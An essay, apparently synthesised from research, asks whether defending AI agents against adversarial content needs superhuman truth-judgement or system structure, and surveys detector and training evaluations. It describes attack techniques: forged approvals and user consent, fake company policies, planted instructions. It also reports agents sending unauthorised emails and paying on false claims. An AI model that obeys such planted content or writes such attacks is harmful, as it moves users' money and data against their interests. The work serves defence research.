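# Must a defence against adversarial content judge truth better than humans, or can system structure suffice?

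## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as searching the web, sending email or making payments. People use agents to handle mail, compare products, write software and book travel, and most of that work requires reading text written by strangers. *Untrusted content* is anything an agent reads that neither its user nor its operator (the organisation that runs it) wrote or vouched for. Most of it is harmless, but some is *adversarial content*, written to make an agent act or report against its user's interests.

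Researchers disagree about what it takes to stop adversarial content. Some think a defence must tell true content from false, perhaps more reliably than any human can, because a competent lie looks just like the truth. Others think designers can limit what untrusted content can cause, so that the agent doesn't need to judge whether the content is true.

### One stream of text

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) adopts the definition of agents used by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models: models using tools in a loop. Roughly, the operator's software assembles a text from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and the model continues that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the continuation has the form of a tool call, such as one to open the newest email, the software carries it out and appends the result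 to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps with another call, until it produces an answer for the user. The operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email are by then all in one sequence. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) calls this joining of trusted and untrusted text the original sin of language models.

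Developers use tags to divide the text a model processes into roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, tool), as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Each role has its own degree of authority, and the model should treat text under the tool tag as information, not as instructions. To test whether models respect the tags, Ye's team wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. They then applied the classifiers to text whose tag and style disagreed, and style had more influence than the tag. When text under the tool tag sounded like a user's, the classifiers identified it mainly as user text and gave the true label less than a fifth of the probability. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% among attempts where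 this confusion was lowest and 70% among those where it was highest.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Attackers used to type commands in the database language SQL into ordinary web forms, and databases executed them. The remedy was the parameterised query, which keeps command and data apart so that the database engine can never treat the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent, because a model has no inner category of "data" or "instruction" and only predicts the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers on that party's behalf. *Adaptive Evaluation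 of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that any firm separation has to come from outside the model, because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data and nothing comparable works inside a language model.

### Prompt injection and attack by content

*Prompt injection* is adversarial content that works by getting the model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is *indirect* when the instructions arrive in material the agent retrieves. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

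However, an attacker does not need to give any instruction. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) classifies attacks by whether the attacker talks to the model directly or leaves text for it to find, and by whether the text works as an instruction or as information.

| | Direct: the attacker types to the model | Indirect: the attacker leaves text for an agent to find |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious instructions** | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to play a character without rules | Indirect prompt injection: a recipe page contains an order to send 50 bitcoin to a wallet |
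| **Malicious data** | Persuasive adversarial prompt: a user invents a grandmother who told a forbidden recipe as a bedtime story | Attack by content: a page promises free flights for life to anyone who sends 50 bitcoin to a wallet |

*Attack by content* is Schlichtkrull's term for adversarial content that contains no instructions and works through false or misleading claims. He compares two sellers who each offer airline tickets for £100. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and the other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The second offer contains no instruction and is an attack only if the seller is lying. If the seller means it, the agent should probably buy.

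A defence that looks for commands finds nothing in such a text. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes this kind of manipulation as largely invisible to current defences. But false claims do not always mislead the agents that read them. The paper also reports an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments falsely claiming that somebody had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

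People use the term "prompt injection" differently, and this causes some of the disagreement about defences. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) treats it as a form of social engineering, the security term for manipulating people instead of breaking machines. One of its examples is an email whose misinformation leads an agent to share bank statements. The narrower definition has the advantage of separating two attacks that call for different defences.

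### A refund of 400 euros

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved the request. Suppose the sum is 400 euros and the email reaches an assistant with access to its user's mailbox and a payment tool. The user has told the assistant to deal with the morning's mail.

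If the sender had added a hidden line ordering any AI system to pay at once, the email would be an indirect prompt injection. Without that line, whether the email is an attack depends on facts outside the message. The same wording can be an attack by content if the sender invented the department head's approval, or ordinary office mail if the approval is real.

"Blocking" the attack can mean several things. A filter might stop the email from reaching the model. Or the operator might let the model read whatever arrives but prevent the harmful action, here a 400-euro payment based on a false claim. Or the goal might be to keep the agent's beliefs and its reports to the user correct, where "beliefs" means whatever the model goes on to treat as given.

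A defence can meet one of these goals and fail another. Deleting the email protects the money but leaves an honest traveller unpaid. Locking the payment tool also protects the money, but the assistant may still report that the department head has approved the refund, and the user may then release the payment by hand. For an agent that only gives advice, accuracy is nearly the only goal that matters. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas et al., 2024) describes an attack that made Bing's search assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. The attack succeeded as soon as the assistant gave the recommendation, so a lock on payments would not have stopped it.

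The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal, and the choice of denominator can change the rate a good deal. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant with an attacker model that rewrote its email after each failure, in three independent runs of up to 15 rounds per case. The unrevised emails they started from had succeeded less than 1% of the time. The attacker model's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, and with all the rounds allowed, the attacker succeeded in 96.7%. An *adaptive attack* is one designed or optimised against the particular defence in place, and results against fixed attacks are weak evidence of how a defence will hold up against one.

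### Truth and authority

An email saying that a refund was approved raises two questions, whether the refund was in fact approved (truth) and whether the email is allowed to cause a payment (authority). The question of authority can often be answered without settling the question of truth. If the company's rule is that only an entry in the expense system releases money, the email is not allowed to cause a payment even if it is entirely true. Conversely, a message from the finance director's verified account may have full authority to release money and still rest on a mistake.

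Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, apply the distinction to software packages. In their example, a publisher falsely writes in its own package's catalogue entry that development of a rival package has been frozen, and a coding agent that reads the claim installs the publisher's package. Checking the claim would require knowing the intentions of the rival's maintainers, which no catalogue records, but a lookup can show whether the publisher owns the rival package. They say the publisher lacks *standing*, because it may describe its own package but is not entitled to make claims about a competitor's. Their rule can be applied without judging whether the claim is true. It does require a language model to work out from ordinary prose which package a sentence is about, and the model can get this wrong.

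Authority is no guide to truth either. In an experiment that *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports, models saw the same claim in paired scenarios, true in one and false in the other, and chose whether to take a protected action. When the claim came with authenticated delegation, that is, proof that its source had been given the authority to make it, Anthropic's Claude chose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often in the false scenarios, and Nvidia's Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. Selection in the true scenarios rose by similar amounts. The credentials made both models more willing to act and no better at discriminating. (The treatment bundled proof of identity with the grant of authority, so the experiment cannot tell which of them moved the models.)

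Models also do not reliably keep track of authority on their own. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that evidence can be relevant to a decision without having the authority to settle it. Across 450 controlled tasks, the researchers held a proposition fixed and changed only the authority of its source. The models were somewhat sensitive to cues about the source, but untrusted evidence still influenced their actions.

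### The argument for superhuman judgement

*Content verification* is defence by judging whether content is malicious or whether its claims are true. Its simplest instrument is a *detector*, a classifier that labels a piece of text as an attack or as harmless. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why the company expects little from detectors alone. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 read like a routine follow-up about restructuring materials. It listed action items and stated that the reader's assistant was fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles and submit the details. It worked half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, detecting a message like this is the same very hard problem as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary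 context.

That comparison easily leads to a much stronger claim, that defence requires *superhuman truth-determination*, which means telling true claims from false ones more reliably than competent humans given the same evidence. No single author seems to defend the whole argument for this, though its parts have published support. The argument has four premises.

1. A useful agent must act on untrusted content.
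2. Whether acting is right depends on whether the content is true.
3. Attackers can write falsehoods that competent humans cannot tell from truths.
4. Nothing but better judgement can separate the two.

If all four hold, a defence that leaves the agent useful has to judge truth better than competent humans do.

The first premise has the widest support. Schneier and Raghavan write that agents' loops "must observe untrusted sources to be useful", since access to the open web is both their selling point and their attack surface. But an agent can observe a source without acting on it. An assistant that only summarised the refund email would avoid one kind of harm, but it would never process a refund.

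The refund email is the best evidence for the second premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the difficulty is knowing whether the right person really gave the approval, and they object that a system that cuts all dependence on outside content will ignore genuine approvals along with forged ones.

Schlichtkrull comes close to the third when he argues that malicious intent is extremely hard to detect from the surface of a text and that language models can imitate the style of truthful writing. His argument is about wording, and people who investigate a claim have more than wording to go on. It is therefore much easier to defend for a reader who has only the email than for one who can also make a phone call. It also leaves open whether a better judge, given only the same email, could succeed where the human fails.

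The fourth premise introduces the word "superhuman" and has the weakest support. Nestaas and colleagues, quoted by Louck and colleagues, write that flagging manipulative web pages "might require determining the truthfulness of overly convincing text". *PIArena* (2026), which describes a platform for testing defences, also calls for content-level verification. When an attacker's aim coincides with the user's task, as when someone plants a wrong answer to the question the user asked, the attack can be plain disinformation, and defences that search for instructions miss it. But the paper's example of verification is cross-referencing against trusted outside sources, which gives the judge more evidence and requires no more skill than a competent human has.

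### The structural reply

*Structural defence* means fixed rules outside the model that limit what untrusted content can cause, whatever its wording. Its proponents can deny the second premise for many actions. Showing the refund email to the user, or placing the request in the department head's approval queue, is right whether or not the email's claim is true. Truth does matter for other actions, but there they can deny the fourth premise, because a clerk can check the approvals register to see whether the department head approved 400 euros, and this takes no unusual judgement.

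David C praises a simple version of the idea, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In this version, a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes information from that party. For example, a stranger cannot pay himself from the company account, so an assistant cannot pay him while reading his mail.

More refined versions track data through the system with *integrity labels*, marks that record whether untrusted content influenced a piece of data. In the refund case, the sum, the account number and the statement about the department head would all carry the mark. A *reference monitor*, a small component outside the model, checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. It would stop a payment whose amount and recipient came from a stranger's email. The refund could then go out only after an *endorsement*, the step at which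 a person or a program accepts untrusted data as fit to influence a protected action. The user might confirm the payment, or the software might match the request against the register. Whoever or whatever endorses the data must still judge whether the request is true, because a careless endorsement can send the money to a liar without breaking any rule. The structure changes where and how often that judgement is needed, who has to make it, and on what evidence.

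The published positions do not fall neatly into two camps. OpenAI likens detection to catching lies and concludes that designers must constrain the impact of manipulation that succeeds, but it also expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents use automated fact-checking to test claims against outside evidence and weigh the reliability of sources. Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. They seek security through "principled system design around language models", in words that Willison quotes, and grant that prompt injection is not fully solved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian hold that prompt injection is becoming a judgement problem, in which a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between acting on false claims and refusing true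 ones.

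## Recognising an attack from its text

The simplest form of content verification checks whether an email looks like an attack, not whether its claims are true. Some developers run a detector over incoming text before the agent's model reads it, and others train the model itself to ignore instructions in retrieved material.

A typical detector is a small language model trained further on harmless prompts and known attacks. It scores each new text by how closely it resembles earlier attacks, and the operator's software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), three widely used detectors, from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and the PIGuard project, work this way.

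Some detectors instead check whether the text changes a model's behaviour. DataSentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat and tells it to ignore the email that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the email has probably diverted it, so DataSentinel flags the email. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the retrieved text, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

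StruQ and SecAlign train models on prompts with an instruction planted in the data portion, teaching them to carry on with the user's task. The models are meant to learn to ignore any instruction in the data portion because of its position. Ye and colleagues found that models attend more to a text's style than to its tag, which is one reason to doubt that they learn exactly this.

### One clause apart

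Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested both defences on emails that contain no recognisable attack wording. They produced 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one version the clause asserts authority, for instance by citing a company policy that already allows the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other it only mentions that an automatic reply would be fine. They banned stock phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and required words like "assistant" to appear in both versions so that no single word would reveal which version was which.

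They then ran two generations of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, on all 8,400 emails and measured the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of each. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The older Prompt Guard reached 0.43 and the newer one 0.59. The older version was therefore slightly more likely to give the higher score to the neutral email than to the attack.

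Meta trained these detectors to spot injection vocabulary, and the emails contain none, so the test does not measure how well they catch the attacks they are meant for. A detector trained on claims of authorisation could probably tell the two versions apart, since the clause is visible in the text. But it would also flag every honest email that mentions a real policy, because a real policy and an invented one can be described in the same words.

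The second experiment compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with SecAlign-70B, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection. Each model had a tool for sending email and read one email from the dataset. When the user had asked for replies, both models sent one in over 97% of cases. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model should have sent nothing, but on emails that asserted authority, the ordinary model sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%.

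SecAlign sent more email whatever the clause said, so the training does not seem to have made the model more gullible about authority. Unauthorised replies to the neutral emails rose just as much, from 49.8% to 85.1%, and the authority clause added only about four percentage points for the ordinary model and three for SecAlign. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training fitted badly with a system prompt that allowed some actions, because it dealt with the syntax of injections or assumed a simpler setting in which no outside action is ever appropriate. The comparison covers one model and one training method, so it is weak evidence about training in general.

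They also gave both models 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, and asked for a summary that flagged anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email. The ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. SecAlign had learned to ignore planted instructions, and it often ignored them even when the user had asked it to report them.

### What the attacker changed, and what helped

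The adaptive attack described in the previous section used 150 of these scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both attacker and target. After each failure, the attacker received a third model's description of how the target had interpreted the claim of authority. The attacker's revisions raised the success rate from 0.7% to 96.7%. The most common winning strategy was to fabricate evidence that the user had already consented. In one example, the assistant identified the original email as a prompt injection but, when shown the revised version, reported that the user had explicitly given permission.

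The winning emails also worked, unchanged, on models the attacker had never tried, succeeding in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also told the attacker to forge nothing and rely on arguments, such as the harm a delay might do. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2, but the researchers treat that figure with caution because the attacker often broke the rule and claimed consent anyway.

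The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. The attacker could read the assistant's system prompt, and that prompt required the assistant to act without writing a draft or asking the user. A real product could let the assistant ask the user, and a single question would have exposed the forgery.

Two further experiments involved no attacker. In the first, a user put the assistant in charge of one kind of task, and a colleague later asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no history to go on. When it had first seen between one and ten legitimate requests from the same colleague, the figure fell to 7.0%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 32.2% to 24.2% and GPT-5.4 from 36.2% to 24.5%. The models still carried out over 90% of legitimate requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act. The history showed them what the user normally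 allowed. (It also gives a patient attacker something to work on, since whoever shapes the early exchanges can shift the assistant's idea of what is normal.)

In the second experiment, one email thread contained both a request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outside contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the researchers added a statement from the user that outside communication needed sign-off, the rate fell to zero for Claude and GPT-5.4 and to 12% for GPT-5.2. The emails were no easier to judge, but the models did better because they had more trusted information about what the user wanted.

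### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted almost all of the original emails and almost none of the revised ones. Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found the same pattern when they tested twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A few of the defences were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, but most were against prompt injection.

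Their attacks all follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model supplied the mutations, and an online competition with more than 500 people.

The attacks succeeded in over 90% of cases against most of the defences. Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks. Adaptive search raised the success rate to above 95% against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a later relative of SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The detectors from Protect AI, Meta and Google each let through more than 90% of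 attacks, and PIGuard, the most resistant detector, let through 71%. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON got past it in 76% of cases. The rate was 95% for an attacker who knew how MELON worked and wrote text that did nothing harmful during the second run.

Many of the successful attack texts look like routine office messages. One mentions a new company policy that anyone who reschedules a meeting must also delete a certain temporary file. Real companies have rules like that, which makes the text hard to recognise as an attack, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector could not flag such notes without many more false alarms on harmless text. Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. Here prompt injection overlaps with attack by content, because the planted request depends on a false statement about company policy.

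The automated attackers had advantages that a stranger sending email would not have, including plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, access to the confidence score. But the human contestants beat every defence they faced with only limited feedback. On a subset of cases where the researchers compared the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

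A detector that does very well on one benchmark can do badly on another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites work by Jia and colleagues on Attention Tracker, a detector with a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of attacks on a different benchmark, and all of them after a trivial change to the attacks.

### The newest models

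Nasr and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models might be made more robust by training them against new attacks generated as they learn. In image recognition, this method gave meaningful robustness, at least to attacks of the kind used, while training against a fixed collection of attacks failed. OpenAI now does something similar with language models. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by self-play and uses to find weaknesses before release.

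OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of training against this attacker. On the company's own tests of indirect injection, the model withstood 99.79% of individual attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell from about one attempt in 27 to about one in 480. In another test, OpenAI left instructions on a simulated message board urging the agent to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Because GPT-Red was used in both the training and the company's injection tests, outside tests are better evidence.

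Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security, supplies most of these. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes later figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report on a public tracker that Gray Swan launched late in 2026.

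| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63.0% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
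| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | – | 27.0% within 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | – | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | – | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's public tracker | – | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | – | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be read as a single ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, at 20.0% and 27.0%, because the two companies used different selections of attacks. According to TechFeed, the benchmark in Anthropic's card has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, while OpenAI used 1,810 attacks. TechFeed also reports that the newer benchmark replaced one that Claude models had nearly saturated, so the fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is also measured across two different tests. Comparisons within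 a test are sounder, and they show rapid progress at Anthropic and OpenAI. They also show a very wide gap between the best and worst models on Gray Swan's tracker, where iAfrica puts Anthropic's models close behind Gemini.

Failures for Opus 4.5 accumulate more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. With a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, or about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. The failures therefore cluster in some combinations of scenario and attack, which break the model quickly, while others seem to resist however often the attacker tries. *Adaptive Evaluation* describes the failure probability as climbing toward certainty with repetition, but these numbers do not establish that. However, an attacker who finds a weak spot can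 keep using it, and a low average over many scenarios does not protect a user whose case is one of the weak ones.

The method of attack matters at least as much as the number of attempts. The Gray Swan benchmarks in the two companies' cards consist of attacks collected beforehand, and on one of them 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that in coding tasks, an adaptive attacker had a 7.03% success rate against the same model, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model's score against attacks collected beforehand is a poor guide to how it would fare against a determined attacker.

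The best result so far comes from browsing, where Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is impressive, though if the scenarios were a random sample, it would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% of scenarios. PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the finding, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark includes successful attacks on the leading models of every provider in long business tasks. It also claims that this is the only known benchmark with successes against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker reports a 2.5% attack success rate for that model.

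Nearly all these tests measure resistance to prompt injection in the narrow sense. OpenAI describes the Gray Swan attacks as instructions, embedded in untrusted content, that try to redirect an agent towards harm such as data theft or unauthorised payments. A model can become very good at refusing such instructions and still be misled by an email that falsely reports an approval.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

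Even a detector that is nearly always right produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, and assume that one email in 10,000 is an attack. A million emails then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless emails. The detector catches 99 of the attacks but also flags 9,999 harmless emails, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

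Somebody who receives 100 emails a day would see roughly one false alarm a day and one real attack every hundred days. If the software deletes whatever the detector flags, they lose roughly one legitimate email a day. If it shows a warning instead, they will have dismissed around a hundred false warnings before one appears on a real attack.

Catching more attacks would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 100, only about one in a hundred of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag only about 0.01% of harmless emails instead of 1%. The frequency of attacks matters just as much. If one email in a hundred were an attack, half of the original detector's alarms would already be correct.

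AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it compares one attack with one harmless text without accounting for how common each is. The detector in the example would have an AUROC close to 1. The arithmetic is the same for any judge, including a person or a much more capable model. An expert who wrongly suspected one honest email in a hundred would raise just as many false alarms.

### Why developers still use them

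Defenders can reply that an imperfect filter is still worth having, and nobody has to delete every email it flags. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a useful but limited component, since they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks. OpenAI writes that most attacks it sees developed against ChatGPT try to extract secrets from a conversation, and that most of those it knows of fail because training has taught the model to refuse.

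Safeguards added around a model can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and measured the share of all attacks on each model that succeeded. For Opus 4.5, this was 8.0% without safeguards. An earlier set of safeguards reduced it only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4, it was 13.8% without safeguards and 2.0% with the improved set.

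An attacker who succeeds once in 70 attempts instead of once in 12 has to send more messages, and each extra message is another chance for somebody to notice. This may make crimes that pay little per victim unprofitable.

The reply is weaker when attempts are easy to repeat or a single success does great harm. If a model gives way to 0.2% of attempts in tests and the same rate holds in real use, a criminal who writes to 10,000 assistants will get about 20 to comply. The real rate may differ. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. Real attackers may be less skilled than Gray Swan's, or may put far more work into one valuable target. A low average failure rate therefore gives little assurance about an assistant that can make large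 payments.

### What a better reader would still lack

The failures of detectors and training in these experiments don't show that a defence must judge truth better than humans, partly because many of the failures had little to do with truth. An assistant whose user has asked only for a summary should not send a reply, even if the company does have the policy that the email cites. An assistant that replies makes a mistake about authority, because it relies on a stranger's email to determine what it is allowed to do.

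These experiments also don't compare models with people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the model that wrote their emails to produce clauses that would fool a careful human reader, but giving that instruction is not a test of whether people are fooled. The people in Nasr's competition wrote attacks and did not try to recognise them. A defence that fails where a competent clerk would have succeeded only needs to become as good as the clerk.

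People who find an instruction on a web page to send money to a stranger are rarely tempted to obey, because a web page has no authority over them. Models have recently become better at refusing such instructions, and are probably catching up with ordinary human competence.

Where truth did matter, the judge usually lacked evidence. Prompt Guard received only an email. A much better reader of the same email would still not have known whether the company had the policy in question. No reader can tell a true claim from a false one when the wording is identical and there is no other evidence (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a version of this as a theorem). The assistant that accepted a message forged in its user's name could have searched the user's sent mail for the original. Its absence would not have proved fraud, since the user might have agreed by phone, but it would have been a good reason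 to ask before sending anything.

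## How well people and models tell true claims from false ones

The third premise of the argument for superhuman judgement is that competent humans cannot tell an attacker's falsehoods from truths. Calling a model "superhuman" means little unless we also say whether it outperformed a clerk who had only the refund email or one who could also make enquiries.

### Reading without checking

People are poor at spotting lies when they have only the message to go on. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies in which 24,483 people judged, without training or aids, whether somebody was lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they were biased towards belief. People whose jobs involve catching liars did about as well as everybody else. Schlichtkrull cites this paper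 to support the claim that human experts perform at or below chance, which slightly understates their accuracy.

Most of those people watched or listened to a stranger rather than reading business email, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well a clerk would do. Still, it makes the premise believable for a clerk who has only the email. It also sets a very low bar. A model that was right 60% of the time on the same material would literally be superhuman, but no sensible company would let it decide which refunds to pay.

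Professional fact-checkers do much better, mainly because they soon leave the page to consult other sources. In *Lateral Reading*, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new browser tabs to look up who was behind it, and reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. Historians are skilled readers, so the fact-checkers' advantage probably came from the evidence they found elsewhere. The third premise is therefore much weaker when a claim leaves public traces and the reader knows how to look for them.

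### Five steps of checking

Schlichtkrull wants AI agents to look outside the document too. He proposes a five-step pipeline, taking most of the steps from automated fact-checking, a research field that tries to reproduce the work of professional fact-checkers. Suppose a user asks an agent to give 50 euros to earthquake relief, and the agent finds the website of a charity it knows nothing about.

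The agent first chooses which claims to check. Searching takes time and money, so it can skip trivial or near-certain claims and focus on those that would do harm if false. In this case, those are the claims that the charity exists and that the bank account belongs to it.

It then retrieves evidence from elsewhere. False claims often recur, so published fact-checks are often a very effective source. Researchers regard using them as cheating, because a claim may have no fact-check when it first appears, but an agent has no reason to avoid them. The wording of the search matters a great deal. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a small comparison on 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six of them, compared with nine when a model wrote the search questions and 16 when human annotators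 wrote them.

The third step is source criticism, in which the agent investigates who runs the site and what others say about them. Automated fact-checking has traditionally left this out. Next, the agent decides whether to believe the claim, and it needs a rule for cases where it finds no evidence or conflicting evidence. Finally, it explains its decision, so that the user may notice if somebody has deceived the agent.

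Explanations can also mislead readers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing. Showing readers the retrieved passages was safer.

### Nineteen models and sixty misleading documents

Schlichtkrull tested part of this pipeline on 19 models, using 60 fictional scenarios about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. He ran the test with no help for the model, with a sentence refuting the document, with a critical note about its source, and with both the sentence and the note.

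| What the model received with the document | Lowest share of misleading documents passed on | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 98.3% |
| A refutation | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| A warning about the source | 0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 0% | 31.7% |

The warnings worked better than the refutations for all 19 models. Cohere's Command R+, the hardest to help, still passed on 76.7% of the documents when they came with a refutation, and 31.7% when they came with both a refutation and a warning.

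Schlichtkrull takes the results as support for using fact-checking as a defence. However, the experimenters wrote the refutations and warnings themselves, and these were always right. The test therefore measures whether a model uses a correct verdict it is given, not whether it could have found that verdict itself, which is harder.

All 60 scenarios were also attacks, so the results can't show how often the models would reject a true document. A model that left everything out of its summaries would have scored perfectly. False rejections matter more because the warnings were so effective. If a critical note about a source is enough to make a model drop a document, a dishonest seller might write such notes about honest competitors.

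### Scores on real claims

Competitions give a better idea of how well software reaches a verdict on its own. The best-known test is AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated and that are labelled "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues) describes the first competition, which gave credit only if a system reached the right verdict and retrieved good enough evidence. The best systems scored 60 to 65% in 2024, according to Schlichtkrull.

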